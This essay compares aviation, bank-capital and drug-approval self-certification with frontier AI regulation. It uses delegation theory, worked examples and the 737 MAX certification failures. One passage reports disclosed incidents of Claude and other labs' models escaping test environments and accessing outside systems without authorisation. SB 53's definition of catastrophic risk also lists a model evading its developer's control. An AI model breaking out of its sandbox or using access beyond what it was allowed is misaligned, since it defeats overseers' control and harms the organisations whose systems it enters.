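# Letting regulated firms certify themselves: aviation, banking and drug approval as precedents for AI

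## Who writes the rule, who tests and who certifies

Governments regulate many products that they understand less well than the companies selling them, a gap economists call information asymmetry. An aircraft manufacturer employs the engineers who designed the flight controls, a bank holds its borrowers' repayment records, and a drug company has usually studied its compound for years before it applies for approval. Public authorities often respond by delegating a regulatory task to someone else, in this case the regulated firm. The arrangement is called self-certification when the firm finds that its own product or practice meets the standard and the regulator accepts that finding.

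Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own rules for handling catastrophic risks, and US governments have so far mostly built on those rules. Three older regimes give some idea of what to expect: aircraft certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), bank capital rules under the international agreement known as Basel II, and drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

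Delegation is more widespread than these cases suggest. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* lists several other American examples. Employers who take extra safety measures can be exempted from routine workplace inspections. The Environmental Protection Agency has run programmes that let companies devise their own ways to comply with its rules. The Department of Agriculture moved part of hog inspection from government workers to slaughterhouse employees. "Self-regulation" is too loose a term for all three, because the agencies gave up different things, respectively a check on the firm, the choice of method and part of the inspection itself.

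### Five tasks

Regulating a product involves five separate tasks: writing the standard, producing the evidence, judging compliance, checking that judgement, and imposing consequences. For an airliner, the standard includes requirements for structural strength and cockpit warnings, and the evidence comes from flight tests and engineering analyses. Whoever judges compliance compares the evidence with the standard and signs a finding, and whoever checks the judgement reviews some of those findings. Consequences include refusing a certificate, grounding a fleet and levying a fine.

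The table shows who performs each task. The AI column describes the United States in December 2026.

| Task | Aircraft (FAA) | Bank capital (Basel II, internal models) | Drugs (FDA) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | FAA | Basel Committee and national authorities | Congress and FDA | Developer, within outlines set by state law |
| Producing the evidence | Manufacturer | Bank | Company that applies for approval | Developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
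| Judging compliance | Company staff for delegated tasks, FAA for the rest | Bank calculates its own requirement, using models its supervisor has approved | FDA | Developer |
| Checking that judgement | FAA | National supervisor | Senior FDA officials and, on appeal, the courts | Outside auditors, under a voluntary accord |
| Imposing consequences | FAA: refuses or revokes certificates, withdraws delegation | National supervisor: withdraws model approval, demands more capital | FDA: refuses or withdraws approval | State attorneys general: fines; federal government: export controls, in one case |

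### How each regime divides the work

The FAA writes certification standards that vary with an aircraft's size and use, and it issues "special conditions" for novel design features that no existing standard covers. Industry does much of the remaining work. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which the FAA established in 2005, a unit inside a company performs certification tasks on the agency's behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), the people doing these tasks are legally distinct from their employer while they act for the FAA. The agency can reverse their decisions, and it can rescind a delegation at any time.

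A regulator can also take back one delegated task and leave the others with the firm. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. According to FAA (2025), the agency withdrew Boeing's power to issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022. It restored part of that power in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternating weeks.

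Bank regulators set a minimum for each bank's capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, published the Basel II standard in 2004, and national authorities then wrote it into their own rules. The minimum is 8% of the bank's assets, with each loan multiplied by its risk weight. A $1 million loan with a risk weight of 100% therefore needs $80,000 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% needs $40,000. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank feeds its own risk estimates into the Committee's formula, so it helps to set its own requirement. The national supervisor must first approve the bank's models.

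Regulators delegate less to companies in drug approval. Congress wrote the core of the standard in 1962, when it required substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The sponsor, the company that pays for a drug's trials and applies for its approval, designs and runs the studies, often through hospitals and contractors. It cannot certify its own drug. FDA staff review the sponsor's data, and the agency decides whether to approve the drug.

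AI developers began writing safety frameworks before legislators required them. In these documents, a company states which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it will then do. California's legislature found in its 2025 statute on frontier models, SB 53, that the major developers had already established such frameworks voluntarily (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The statute now requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. New York will have a similar law from January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

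Neither California nor New York requires an agency to approve a model before release. New York's original act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required an independent audit every year. Legislators removed both provisions in the 2026 amendments, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

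The federal government has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which leaves industry to write them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as formalising industry self-regulation. That seems right, although the external auditor would at least bring in someone from outside the company to check. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January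 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

### Who can refuse

In all three precedents, a public body wrote the standard and could withhold approval. Boeing's employees could sign findings that a design complied with regulations, but the FAA wrote those regulations. A bank could estimate the chance that a borrower would default, but the Basel Committee had fixed the formula that converted this estimate into a capital requirement.

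Light sport aircraft are an exception in aviation because industry wrote the rule. As of 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, they met industry consensus standards instead of standards written into regulation. These were single-engine recreational planes with one or two seats, weighing less than 1,320 pounds in most cases, so a single accident could kill very few people. For airliners, the FAA kept the standard in its own regulations. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, write their own rules for the gravest risks their products pose.

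The federal government has nevertheless blocked access to AI models once. In early June 2026 an executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone the next day. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the ban and its reversal as volatile. OpenAI then limited the first release of its next model at the government's request.

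Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events support much of that description. The federal government has shown that it can stop a release, but unlike the FAA or the FDA, it has no public standard for when it will. In October Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers. The states do have public rules, but no power to refuse a release.

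### Three shortages behind "lack of expertise"

The usual explanation for delegation is that the regulator lacks expertise, which can mean at least three things. The agency may lack knowledge, so that nobody on its staff could evaluate the evidence even with unlimited time. It may have capable staff but too few of them. Or it may lack access, because the firm holds the data or the product and the agency cannot examine them. Brookings makes similar distinctions about the FAA, discussing technical complexity, limited resources and a firm's incentive to withhold information under separate headings.

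The FAA was most short of staff time. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 employees and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and the Seattle office that deals mainly with Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees. The agency defends delegation on the grounds that having company staff handle routine work lets its own engineers concentrate on safety-critical and novel questions. The FAA was also short of expertise, partly because manufacturers pay engineers better.

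In banking, access to information probably mattered most. Supervisors had staff who could build a credit model, but they did not have each bank's loan-by-loan history or its daily contact with borrowers. Although they could demand records, using them for every bank would also have taken a lot of staff time.

The FDA employs physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists with deep expertise, and it can require sponsors to show their data. It does not run the trials itself because testing every candidate drug would take far more money and staff.

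Frontier AI has all three shortages, most notably of access. The most capable models may stay inside a company for months before the public sees them. The June 2026 order asks developers to submit models for testing 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary. California receives summaries of developers' risk assessments for internally used models, by default every three months, but these provide far less than access to the models would. Qualified outsiders are also scarce. An earlier draft of SB 53 delayed a planned audit requirement until 2030 to give what a California State Assembly committee analysis called a nascent industry of AI auditors time to grow.

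Delegating a task to the better-informed party helps less with frontier AI, because developers themselves do not yet know some of what a regulator would want to know about their models. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents.

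The remedy depends on whether a regulator lacks access, staff time or knowledge. A legislature can fix a lack of access by granting powers of inspection, without any delegation. More money buys staff time fairly quickly and knowledge more slowly. Delegation relieves overworked staff at once, but it doesn't by itself help the agency judge the work it has handed over.

### What "catastrophic risk" means

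The legal threshold for a catastrophic AI risk is much lower than the term suggests in ordinary speech, where it can mean anything up to human extinction. Anthropic, for example, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for investors, which Basu cites from a Reuters report.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

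- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from other sources, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. New York uses the same definition and adds that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The threshold was higher in earlier versions, at more than 100 people in the earlier California draft and 100 or more in New York's original act.

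Fifty casualties is a low threshold for such a word, given that each of the two 737 MAX crashes killed more than 150 people. The list of model behaviours and the single-incident condition each narrow the definition far more than the casualty count does. The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up over many smaller events.

Other definitions are broader than California's. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarized by the Center for American Progress, sorts frontier risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks such as mass job displacement. California's definition covers the worst cases of misuse and malfunction but not job losses.

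Legislators in California and New York set part of the standard by defining how much harm counts as a catastrophe. They left the developer to decide what a model must be able to do before it poses such a risk, which tests will show that it can, and which safeguards must follow.

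## Theory: when should a regulator defer to a firm that knows more?

Economists analyse when to delegate a decision with a model of two parties. One has authority over the decision, while the other knows a relevant fact that the first does not, but would prefer a different decision. Bengt Holmström formulated this delegation problem in 1977, and *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes its central trade-off. The party in charge can use the other's knowledge only by granting it discretion, and the other will use some of that discretion to move the decision towards what it prefers.

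### Four ways to set a standard

Suppose a regulator has to decide how strict a safety requirement should be for a new product, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level, s, depends on how dangerous the product is. The firm knows s, while the regulator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator wants the requirement set at s. The firm wants it set at s − b, where b is the firm's bias, the amount by which its preferred requirement is too lax. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the requirement and its own target, so a miss of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 0.1.

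The model also assumes that both sides know b, that the firm learned s at no cost, and that there are no fines or payments. The firm can say anything it likes about s, and the regulator cannot check. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) studies the same model, except that the informed party wants a higher number instead of a lower one, which leaves the losses unchanged.

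If the regulator decides alone, its best choice is the midpoint, 0.5. Its expected loss is then the variance of s, 1/12 (about 0.083).

The regulator could instead ask the firm. It can't take the answer literally, because the firm would then always understate s by b. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the firm will in effect report only which interval s lies in. With b = 0.1 there can be at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 1, and the regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.35 or 0.85. A firm with s = 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. If s is lower the firm prefers 0.35, and if s is higher it prefers 0.85, so it has no reason to lie. An interval of width w adds w³/12 to the expected loss, so the total is (0.343 + 0.027)/12, or about 0.031. The report that a product needs strict treatment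 is the more precise of the two, because it goes against the firm's interest.

Koessler (2008) derives the general formula in lecture slides also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*. The number of intervals, n, is the largest whole number for which 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1, and the regulator's loss is 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3. With b = 0.3 there is only one interval, so what the firm says carries no information and the regulator returns to 0.5.

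Under full delegation the firm simply chooses s − b. The regulator misses its target by b every time and loses b².

The last option is to delegate with a limit, letting the firm choose any level that is at least b. The firm still picks s − b when s is above 2b, but when s is below 2b the floor binds and the firm picks b. The first case contributes (1 − 2b)b² to the expected loss and the second contributes 2b³/3, for a total of b² − 4b³/3. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no other binding rule, even a randomized one, does better when b is at most 0.5. The floor is set at b because, as Ball and Gao state, the best limit should equal the regulator's own best choice for the cases in which it binds. Here those cases run from 0 to 2b, and their average is b.

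| Regulator's approach | Expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Consults the firm | 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Delegates | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegates with the best limit | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.009 | 0.054 |

### What moves the answer

When the firm's bias is small, the regulator's loss from delegating is about an eighth of its loss from relying on its own guess. The two losses are equal at a bias of 1/√12, or about 0.289, which is the standard deviation of the regulator's beliefs about s. So at a bias of 0.3, the firm's knowledge no longer makes up for its different preferences. Limiting the firm's discretion raises the break-even bias to 0.5. The benefit of the limit is small when the bias is small but grows substantially as the bias increases.

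The loss from full delegation at b = 0.3 depends on the model letting the firm choose a level below zero if s is smaller than b. If zero were the minimum, the loss would be 0.072 and delegation would still beat the regulator's guess, because the minimum would limit the firm's choice.

Delegation also beats consultation whenever the firm's advice carries any information, which in this example means a bias below 0.25. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) attributes this to commitment. A regulator that consults can still use the advice however it likes, so the firm words its advice defensively. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting, that the party in charge should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to its own uncertainty.

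Under that comparison, whether an agency should delegate depends partly on its own expertise. Suppose its engineers can narrow s to a range half as wide. The expected loss from deciding alone falls to a quarter of its former value, about 0.021, and the break-even bias for full delegation falls to 0.144. Full delegation to a firm with a bias of 0.2 was therefore worthwhile before the agency hired those engineers, but not afterward.

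Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the party in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This seems to conflict with practice in aviation and drug approval, where the regulator's power to refuse is central. The likely explanation is that an FDA reviewer can base a refusal on trial data, whereas the regulator in these models has only the firm's word.

The ranking changes if the firm can prove to the regulator what s is. Koessler notes that the regulator can then learn the truth and lose nothing. A firm with a safe product would hand over the proof, so the regulator can treat silence as a sign of danger. A second party that knows s can also help. If both parties want a lax rule, the regulator can adopt the stricter of their two reports, and neither gains by misreporting. This fails if they collude, or if the second depends on the first for its fees, as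 an auditor often does.

People may also be more candid than the theory assumes. Koessler summarises two laboratory versions of the consultation game in which the informed players revealed more than the theory predicts, although the decision-makers still earned less as the bias grew. Consultation may therefore work somewhat better than the table implies, though a firm with lawyers and a product to sell may not behave like a laboratory participant.

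A more serious omission for new technologies is that the firm may not know s either. In Ball and Gao's model, the firm starts out not knowing s and can pay to investigate. Discretion then has a second use, because a firm with no say in the outcome has little reason to investigate. When the firm's bias is small, the best rule limits the firm's choices and, within that limit, forbids the option it would choose if it had learned nothing, along with others close to it. Ball and Gao also cite earlier work in which an unattractive default encourages investigation. Drug approval has such a default, because a sponsor without trials cannot sell its drug. California and New York set no such default for frontier AI, so a developer that has learned little about its model can still release it.

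### Penalties, and when they arrive too late

The regulator in the worked example never learns s, but real regulators often learn it later, when a loan defaults or an aircraft crashes, and can then punish a firm whose earlier claims look wrong.

*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) applies this idea to banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models. A bank can choose among several plausible models and report the most flattering. Colliard distinguishes this "hidden model" problem from an honest modelling mistake. He proposes penalising any bank whose losses were very unlikely under the model it reported. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs suffered several such losses in a row, each of which should have happened once in 10¹³⁵ years according to its own models. In Colliard's model, suitable penalties lead banks to report truthfully, and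 the regulator does as well as if it had known the risk all along.

Regulators have difficulty penalizing banks that understate the risk of rare, very large losses. Two risk models may agree about ordinary years and differ only about disasters, so the regulator learns that a bank was too optimistic only after a disaster, when the bank is in default and cannot pay a penalty. Colliard finds that a regulator could still get truthful reports by promising to rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and to abandon those that had reported low risk. If such rescues are impossible, the regulator must either require enough capital that every bank could still pay the penalty, or reward banks for reporting high risk. A regulator would face the same problem with an AI developer if its model caused more damage than the company was worth.

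Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, works out how large the penalties need to be. In her model, a bank that reports a lower probability of failure holds less capital now but pays a larger penalty if it fails. A bank that is indifferent to risk will report honestly only if each dollar of capital it saves by lowering its report adds 1/p dollars to the penalty, where p is the true probability of failure. That is $20 if p is 5%, and $1,000 if p is 0.1%. A smaller penalty is enough for a bank that dislikes risk. Sizova concludes that the Basel penalties for trading losses are set for banks more cautious than real ones, and notes that Basel III halved them.

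The same reasoning applies to fines for breaking a safety framework. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of paying New York's top fine of $3 million, the fine gives it a financial reason to comply only if a breach would save it less than $300,000. Concern for its reputation and the threat of private lawsuits may also discourage a breach, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent for a company of this size.

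Where penalties are unavailable, Colliard recommends making required capital depend less on what the bank reports. The output floor, which stops model-based capital from falling below a set share of what the standard formula gives, resembles the limit in the worked example. Colliard warns that floors and similar backstops can backfire. They bind on the safest banks, which then lend less. This raises interest rates and makes further lending more profitable, so riskier banks have a stronger motive to pick an optimistic model and lend more. The worked example cannot capture this effect because it has only one firm.

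### Capture and lost skill

All these models assume that the regulator wants what the public wants. That assumption fails under regulatory capture, when an agency comes to favour the industry it oversees. Brookings describes two routes to capture at the FAA. Boeing's considerable influence in Congress helped it win wider delegation in 2018. Senior officials also had career reasons to cooperate with the company, and the FAA's head of aviation safety had moved from the agency to an industry trade group and back.

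In the worked example, suppose capture has moved the regulator's target 0.1 towards that of the firm with a bias of 0.3. The regulator now sets the floor at 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the public's expected loss rises from 0.054 to 0.063. The floor falls by twice the shift because the regulator wants a laxer result and also sees less need to restrain a firm whose target is now closer to its own. If the regulator comes to share the firm's target fully, the floor disappears and the loss rises to 0.090, slightly more than if an honest but ignorant regulator had guessed.

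Loss of skill works more slowly. An agency that stops testing products will eventually employ fewer people who know how to test them. As its uncertainty about s grows, it makes larger errors when it decides alone, so delegating looks more attractive each time. An official who compares the options may then correctly conclude that the firm should do the work, partly because the agency gave it up years earlier. The agency also needs skill to set a limit, since the right floor depends on b and on the range of risks the product might pose.

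It is hard to say how much delegation erodes a regulator's skills in practice. According to Brookings, an independent task force found that the FAA had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects of the 737 MAX. Delegation may have caused this, but low pay and thin staffing would have had much the same effect.

### Two defences of relying on firms

Some scholars defend reliance on firms on grounds that the models leave out, one of which is the kind of rule a regulator can sensibly write. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) contrast three approaches in *Management-Based Regulation*. A technology-based rule tells the firm what equipment to use, and a performance-based rule tells it what result to achieve. Management-based regulation requires the firm to carry out a planning process aimed at a public goal, but gives it flexibility in how it reaches that goal. Their case studies come from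 food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. This approach is attractive for a food plant, for example, because its managers know better than any agency where their production line could become contaminated. SB 53's safety-framework requirement is management-based regulation in this sense.

The approach requires more of the regulator than it first appears to. Coglianese and Lazer themselves conclude that it entangles public and private bodies far more than other forms of regulation do, because officials have to intervene at several stages and because "good management" is ambiguous. An agency without enough staff to write a detailed standard may well have too few to judge a plan. Coglianese and Nash find in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable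 enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

A duty to plan, with no minimum that the plan must achieve, is what the worked example calls delegation without a floor. It should therefore work well only where the firm's interests are close to the public's. Publishing the plan may narrow the gap between those interests by exposing a weak plan to criticism, but it does less to show whether the plan is adequate, which is what outsiders know least about.

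The other defence is that regulators of complex technology have no real alternative. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, examines how the FAA certifies new aircraft designs. He argues that a regulator of high technology faces an unavoidable barrier, because technical judgement depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The FAA therefore has to leave technical questions to the manufacturer's engineers and regulate at a distance, by assessing whether those engineers deserve trust.

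This is a persuasive account of why the FAA delegates, and it explains why bigger budgets alone would not end the practice. But it has gaps as a justification. Retired engineers and a rival's staff may also have tacit knowledge, so the argument doesn't establish that the firm's own employees should make the judgement. The argument also makes skill loss more worrying, because if officials can learn only by doing the work, each task they hand over leaves them less able to make these judgements themselves. And assessing trust amounts to estimating b for a particular group of people, who have a strong incentive to appear trustworthy and whose employer may pressure them after the assessment.

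Downer (2016) distinguishes between technologies in *The Aviation Paradox: Why we can 'Know' Jetliners but not Reactors*. Airliners of broadly similar design make millions of flights, and investigators study the crashes, so a regulator can compare a manufacturer's past assurances with what happened. A regulator has much less evidence for trusting a company that builds a few unusual machines, or a new kind of machine every few months. Frontier AI models are used heavily every day, which produces a long record of ordinary failures, but they have almost no record on the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks are meant to address.

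### How large is the bias?

Every result above depends on the bias b, which the theory does not determine. The bias is the gap between the caution a firm would choose and the caution the public would want, so it depends mainly on how much of the harm the firm would bear. Brookings reports an argument that the bias should be small in aviation because crashes tend to happen soon after a mistake and investigators can usually say who was responsible, so manufacturers bear the consequences of compromising on safety. It adds that these considerations did not seem to deter Boeing, which was under pressure to keep pace with Airbus. Environmental damage can take decades to appear and is harder to trace, which suggests a larger bias.

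Uncertainty about b is a reason for caution. A regulator that believed a firm's bias to be 0.25 would delegate, expecting a loss of 0.063 against 0.083 from deciding alone. If the bias is instead equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45, the average is still 0.25, but the expected loss from delegating rises to 0.103, which is worse than deciding alone. This is because the higher bias adds far more to the loss than the lower bias removes. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that a regulator sufficiently averse to large errors should set a single limit for every firm, instead of offering different terms to try to sort the trustworthy firms from the rest.

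The assumption of squared error may also mislead when the harm is catastrophic, because it treats a rule that is too strict as equally harmful to one that is too lax by the same amount. If excessive laxity could kill thousands of people while excessive strictness delays a product, the regulator's best guess moves above 0.5 and the case for a high floor gets stronger.

Researchers can at least look for signs of bias in how firms behave, and Colliard proposes a test for banks. If banks choose their risk models strategically, a rise in capital requirements or in demand for loans should push more of them towards optimistic models. If optimistic models are honest mistakes, a rise in capital requirements should not affect which models banks choose.

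## Accident investigations: the FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 passengers and crew within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

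In the theory of delegation, the firm's bias is a number. Investigators of the 737 MAX obtained emails, test records and interviews that show how Boeing's bias worked in practice and how little of it the FAA could see. They also found failures that had little to do with delegation, so this famous case is harder to use as a precedent than it may seem.

### How the FAA shares certification with Boeing

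The FAA issues three kinds of approval for an airliner. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the system for building copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate clears each finished aircraft. The dispute over MCAS concerns the type certificate.

The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by five aviation experts whom the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes, describes how the MAX was certified. Boeing applied for the certificate in January 2012. The company and the FAA first agreed on the certification basis, the list of regulations the aircraft had to meet. They then agreed on 93 certification plans, each explaining how Boeing would show that some part of the aircraft complied, for example by flight test or engineering analysis. For each plan, the FAA decided whether its own engineers or Boeing's ODA unit, acting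 on the FAA's behalf, would confirm compliance. The agency issued the certificate on 8 March 2017.

The FAA may not delegate exemptions, special conditions, approval of unproven technology, or findings that an unusual design is as safe as the rules require. It decides whether to delegate other work based on the risk of a mistake and its confidence in the company. It relies heavily on information that the company supplies early in the project, so a manufacturer that describes a new feature as minor can influence who examines it.

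Boeing selects, employs and pays the members of its ODA unit, and the FAA oversees the appointment process. The unit had 1,399 members when the Special Committee reported, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. Its administrator must be a full-time Boeing employee. FAA rules require Boeing to protect members from interference and from other duties that conflict with their work for the agency. Boeing must run internal programmes for this purpose, including an anonymous reporting tool.

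An FAA team audits the unit in detail every two years. Each specialist on the team also reviews the unit's work in their field every year, and the team reads the notices that open new projects. Most of its members come from the FAA's Boeing oversight office, which had 47 employees, according to the inspector general's figures in World of Aviation. The office had about one employee for every 30 unit members, and it also had its own certification work to do.

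Delegation is much older than this arrangement. The government appointed its first private designees, doctors who examined pilots, in 1927, and Boeing employees acted as individual designees on the 707 in the 1950s. In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks objected that "the regulated are regulating themselves", but Congress left the system in place after a review. Boeing moved to the ODA programme in 2009. In 2012 and 2018 Congress passed laws directing the FAA to delegate more.

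The move from individuals to organisations changed what the FAA supervises. An FAA adviser observes and rates the work of each individual designee. With an ODA, the agency mainly checks that the company's system works, and the company supervises its own unit members day to day.

On the MAX, the FAA initially kept responsibility for 58 of the 93 certification plans, or 62%, and 67 of the 129 flight-test plans. It delegated more as work progressed, as is normal for a large project. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports the inspector general's finding that Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of the certification work by 2016. Their share included the plans for the flight controls and stabilizer, which covered MCAS. The Special Committee stresses that the FAA delegated the flight-control system only after several years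 of design review. But Boeing changed MCAS substantially in 2016, so much of that review concerned a less powerful version of the software.

### MCAS on its way through certification

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became abnormally high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to lower the nose and help prevent a stall.

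The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. A single faulty sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down in normal flight.

Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of its speed trim system, which had flown for 200 million hours on earlier 737s. As a result, MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the agency, according to the inspector general, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a June 2013 email about a plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim to avoid tougher certification requirements and effects on pilot training. A member of Boeing's ODA unit, whose authorized representatives act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

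Boeing later gave MCAS significantly more power to lower the nose. It sent the FAA no certification documents about the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reports that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but the engineers certifying the aircraft did not. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

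Those assessments rated a false activation of MCAS as less hazardous than a runaway stabilizer, an emergency pilots already train for. Boeing and the FAA expected a malfunction to look like a runaway stabilizer, so they expected the crew to follow the same checklist. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny.

The hazard rating depended on how fast pilots would react. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. One Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test, and no rule required it to.

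Boeing had also not told pilots that MCAS existed. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, so the expected response could work. But the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power, and on the next flight MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

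Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep MCAS out of pilot training. It was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator sessions. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA didn't require it, and concluded that pilots needed no additional training or procedures for MCAS.

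### Which failures came from delegation?

If FAA engineers had done all the work that Boeing's unit did, they would probably have prevented only some of these failures.

| Failure | Main cause | Would using FAA engineers have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Boeing representative's concerns about MCAS did not reach the FAA | Delegation | Probably |
| Boeing sent no certification documents on the stronger MCAS | Concealment | Only if they had learned of the change another way |
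| Guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds | Standard | No |
| The review did not assess the combined effect of many changes on the crew | Derivative-aircraft rules | Probably not |
| FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not | FAA management | Probably not |

The clearest failure of delegation occurred in 2016, when an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. House investigators found that colleagues dismissed some of the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and that the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. If an FAA engineer had had the same concerns, someone at the agency would at least have known about them.

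In November 2016, while the MAX was being certified, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. According to results a whistleblower gave House investigators, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These percentages may not hold for all the representatives, because people under pressure may have been more likely to answer, or less likely if they distrusted the survey. Even so, the results gave Boeing evidence of a problem before the FAA certified the aircraft.

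However, FAA staff also faced pressure. In a draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff from February 2020, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report safety issues, and 49% believed safety concerns would not be addressed. House investigators also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. Moving a decision from Boeing to the FAA would not have guaranteed independence, because Boeing had influence there too.

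Boeing's concealment is harder to classify as a failure of delegation. Boeing withheld the documents as the applicant, and manufacturers produce the evidence for certification with or without delegation. But delegation made the withholding easier to sustain, because the people meant to represent the FAA inside Boeing were Boeing employees. The theory of disclosure suggests that a regulator can treat a firm's silence as a warning. This works only if the regulator knows there is something to disclose, and the FAA's certification engineers did not know that MCAS had changed.

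The FAA's rules were weak on human error. According to the Special Committee, they did not require tests of MCAS for combinations of mechanical and human failure. Both the FAA and Boeing flew the aircraft with MCAS on and off, but they relied on analysis to assess a false activation. An FAA engineer applying the same rules could have reached the same conclusion as Boeing's unit.

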